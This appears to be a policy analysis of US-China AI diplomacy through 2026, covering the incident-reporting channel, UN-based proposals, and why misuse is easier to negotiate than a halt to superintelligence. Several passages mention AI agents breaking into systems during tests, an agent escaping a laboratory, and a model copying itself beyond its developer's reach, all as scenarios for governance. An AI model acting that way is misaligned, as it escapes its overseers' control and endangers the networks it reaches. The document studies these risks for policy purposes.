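These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains that the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted relief from the chip controls. A Chinese diplomat could think chips were the more urgent problem without considering loss of control speculative.

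One agreement followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because each government already preferred to act that way, whatever the other did.

### How the talks restarted

Washington and Beijing did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. The turning point came in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese officials first suspected the announcement was hype or a pretext for restricting access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed, which gave Beijing a reason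 to want talks.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The Chinese announcement did not define the dialogue's scope. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that China's ambassador in Washington had spoken of checking the brakes before setting off, which could cover far more than terrorism.

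Chinese scholars proposed agendas that combined present and extreme risks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua listed loss of control over agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes among the cross-border risks to assess, and also wanted talks on employment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan listed AI-enabled fraud alongside loss of control in autonomous systems. Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow topics such as testing methods, joint exercises and communication about incidents. None of the three treated loss of control as too speculative for diplomats or made it the main subject.

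Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. On September 20, he proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry later said this round of trade consultations included the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

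Adding AI to the trade talks put it before senior officials who meet often. But neither the US Treasury nor the Chinese commerce ministry tests frontier models. Asia Society had also warned in June that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate the many agencies involved. The new channel therefore risked repeating the weakness of the Geneva talks with different ministries.

### What the September and November summits produced

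When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next round due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued the working groups that came out of it.

The two governments announced the dialogue under different names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments had agreed to discuss AI, but readers who know the usual meaning of superintelligence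 could easily conclude from the White House's wording that the talks would be about machines far more capable than people.

They also did not say what counts as an incident. The omission probably made agreement easier two weeks after Hu Xijin and others had accused Amodei of caging Chinese AI, but it will matter when somebody has to decide whether to call. An American official might expect to hear about an agent that had escaped from a laboratory, while a Chinese official who followed TC260's emergency guidelines might think first of large-scale false information. By mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

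The channel could still be useful, even to officials who don't believe in superintelligence. Xiao Qian warned in May that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company during a test, as American agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have good reason to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the break-in.

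In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to impose new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Xinhua also reported that Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

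Bessent described a firmer result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's report mentions only human control of AI in general, so Bessent's statement is the only evidence so far of the military agreement. Neither account mentions a separate round of the dialogue due that month. The presidents plan to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

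### The multilateral proposals

China prefers to put AI governance under the United Nations and to include developing countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization in July 2025, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Its announced goals were to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, and coordinate governance. A year later, 29 countries signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization.

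Only the third goal has much to do with safety, and it could cover almost anything. Concordia AI noticed a similar emphasis at the 2025 conference, in the official summary of a meeting of ministers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, which gave more space to closing the AI gap than to preventing risks. This makes sense for governments whose countries have no frontier developers, because they are already losing out by going without the technology and can do little to stop a developer in Shanghai or San Francisco from losing control of a model. An organization that serves these members well may never host talks between the two leading AI powers about their most dangerous systems.

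The conference also issued an action plan with more specific safety proposals, including shared platforms for mutually recognized tests, exchange of threat information, and emergency response. But it issued the plan in its own name rather than the central government's, and no ministry publicly took responsibility for carrying it out.

A group of about 40 experts made a far more demanding proposal at the World Internet Conference in November 2025. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work, as they did with Qiao Qian on the 2026 report that put superintelligence among the risks needing safeguards in advance. Concordia AI summarizes the 2025 plan, which would work through the UN in three stages:

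- Countries would agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival, and jointly restrict AI in sensitive areas involving weapons of mass destruction and missiles.
- They would share evaluation tools and testing platforms so that they could warn one another early.
- When they identified a catastrophic risk, emergency protocols would allow them to suspend dangerous experiments and halt the deployment of models.

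The third stage has the same difficulty as Zhou Hui's safety valve, because somebody has to decide when the danger is serious enough. The problem is harder internationally, since a government would have to stop its own developers based on a collective judgment that its rivals had helped make. The second stage could work without the third, because countries that had practiced with the same tests would at least be arguing about the same results.

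Political support was limited. The Cyberspace Administration of China organizes the conference, but the official summaries of its opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety. The US government is a larger obstacle. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

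### What American advisers recommend

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose keeping the dialogue's aims modest so that it can continue. They had urged the two countries' presidents to restart the talks, and they recommend that technical experts exchange information regularly, without bargaining. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, then act on what it learned for its own reasons. The talks would cover cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and reliability failures that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. They would exclude chip controls, China's preference for open-weight models and Chinese access to American models.

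The September agreement followed much of this advice, though it did not put technical experts in charge. The plan is weak because it doesn't address dangers that neither country can reduce alone. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines only after a long period of building trust, and a self-improving system might emerge before then.

McGuire estimates that the United States leads China in AI by eight months, and he wants to extend that lead to eighteen or twenty-four. He argued in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit that Beijing uses safety talks to seek technology it needs to catch up. He accepts a dialogue limited to safety but wants "maximum pressure" alongside it, through export controls without loopholes. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and fear detection enough to keep its promises.

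His best evidence is that China has long been wary of arms control and that its leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline within nine months. Geneva also fits his account. The events since May fit it less well, because Beijing accepted an incident channel while chips were not up for negotiation. But the channel puts no limit on Chinese AI, so it doesn't test his main prediction, that Beijing would reject or break an agreement with real constraints. Nobody has tested that prediction yet, because Trump has refused to restrain American companies.

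The more serious objection is to seeking safety through a technological lead. Cai Cuihong argues that the harder each country tries this, the less safe both may become. A government that is falling behind could negotiate, as McGuire expects, or hurry, as Huawei's Eric Xu advised Chinese developers to do. Events in the week of the Shenzhen summit give each view a little support. Washington tightened its chip controls on November 16, and Xi still asked for coordination on AI risks three days later, but China offered no new limits in public.

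There is a deeper disagreement about whether the talks should cover chips. Fudan University's commentary calls chips the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity on AI, while McGuire, Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander all insist on keeping them out. Former American officials have since also argued that the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That argument may persuade skeptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese ministries a good reason not to send their technical experts.

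The most hopeful account is a three-page memo from July 2026, which MIRI compiled to show that China wants to coordinate. The memo cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who compared reckless competition among countries to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. It also cites Zhang Jun, China's UN ambassador in 2023, who wanted people to be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments.

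The memo's quotations show that Chinese leaders do mention the subject. But it collects only hopeful statements, so readers can't compare them with less hopeful ones, and it leaves out CAICT's ranking and TC260's description of innovation as the first priority. It also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, although the association debuted in Paris four months earlier. More importantly, the officials it quotes ask for rules, warning systems and human control. The only supporter of a pause in the memo is a scientist, Zeng Yi. Since a stop button works on systems that have already been built, a government can want one on every model and still build models as fast as it can.

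### Why hacking is easier to discuss than a halt

Independent criminals who use AI to attack banks are a problem for both the Chinese and US governments. According to Fudan University's commentary, Bessent's focus on non-state actors shifted the conversation from military rivalry to a threat that both sides could accept. The two governments already cooperate against telecom and online fraud, a related present risk, and Xi said in Shenzhen that this work had produced results.

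Chinese officials also have less to settle among themselves about autonomous cyberattacks than about superintelligence. Since the break-ins of 2026, the main Chinese methods for ranking risks all support acting on such attacks, but they still lead to different conclusions about superintelligence. Chinese diplomats can hardly negotiate a halt to superintelligence development while the country's experts disagree about whether it is necessary.

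Precautions against misuse also help a country without a deal. If China tests its models for hacking ability and fixes its banks' software, Chinese banks are safer even if the United States does nothing. The case for halting work on superintelligence, by contrast, depends on the disputed chance that people would lose control of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence would bring a country a gain of 1 if people kept control of it and a loss of 9 if they didn't. If *p* is the chance of losing control, the expected value of building it is (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, which equals 1 − 10*p*. A government that puts the chance at 1 percent expects a gain of 0.9 and sees no reason to stop, while one that puts it at 30 percent expects a loss of 2.

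Even two governments that both believed the 30 percent figure would have trouble stopping. If only one stopped, it would still face the danger from the other's system and would also fall behind. Each would need to see inside the other's laboratories and data centers to confirm that it had stopped. McGuire thinks nobody could verify an agreement that limited China's AI. The victim of a cyberattack, by contrast, has logs and can often tell at least that something happened.

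Asia Society points out that Chinese operations against American infrastructure make anything to do with cyberattacks sensitive, and suggests that biological and nuclear misuse may be more promising topics for early technical exchanges. It raises loss of control only in its most optimistic scenario.

Bessent's goal of keeping powerful models from criminals creates another obstacle to talks. The surest way to achieve it is to withhold the models' weights, but nearly all of China's leading models are open, and Z.ai withheld even GLM-5.3 for only two weeks. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to withhold weights as an attempt to hold back its companies. The governments can compare ways to make open models safer, but they can hardly mention withholding weights, the most effective precaution.

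The two governments might be able to agree to a halt if it were conditional. They could promise in advance that after a confirmed event, such as a model copying itself onto machines its developer can't reach, the country concerned would suspend the project and notify the other. Skeptics could accept this, as they could the "if-then" safety policies proposed for Chinese developers. The promise would still need inspectors and might take effect too late, but it would give the incident channel its first defined trigger.
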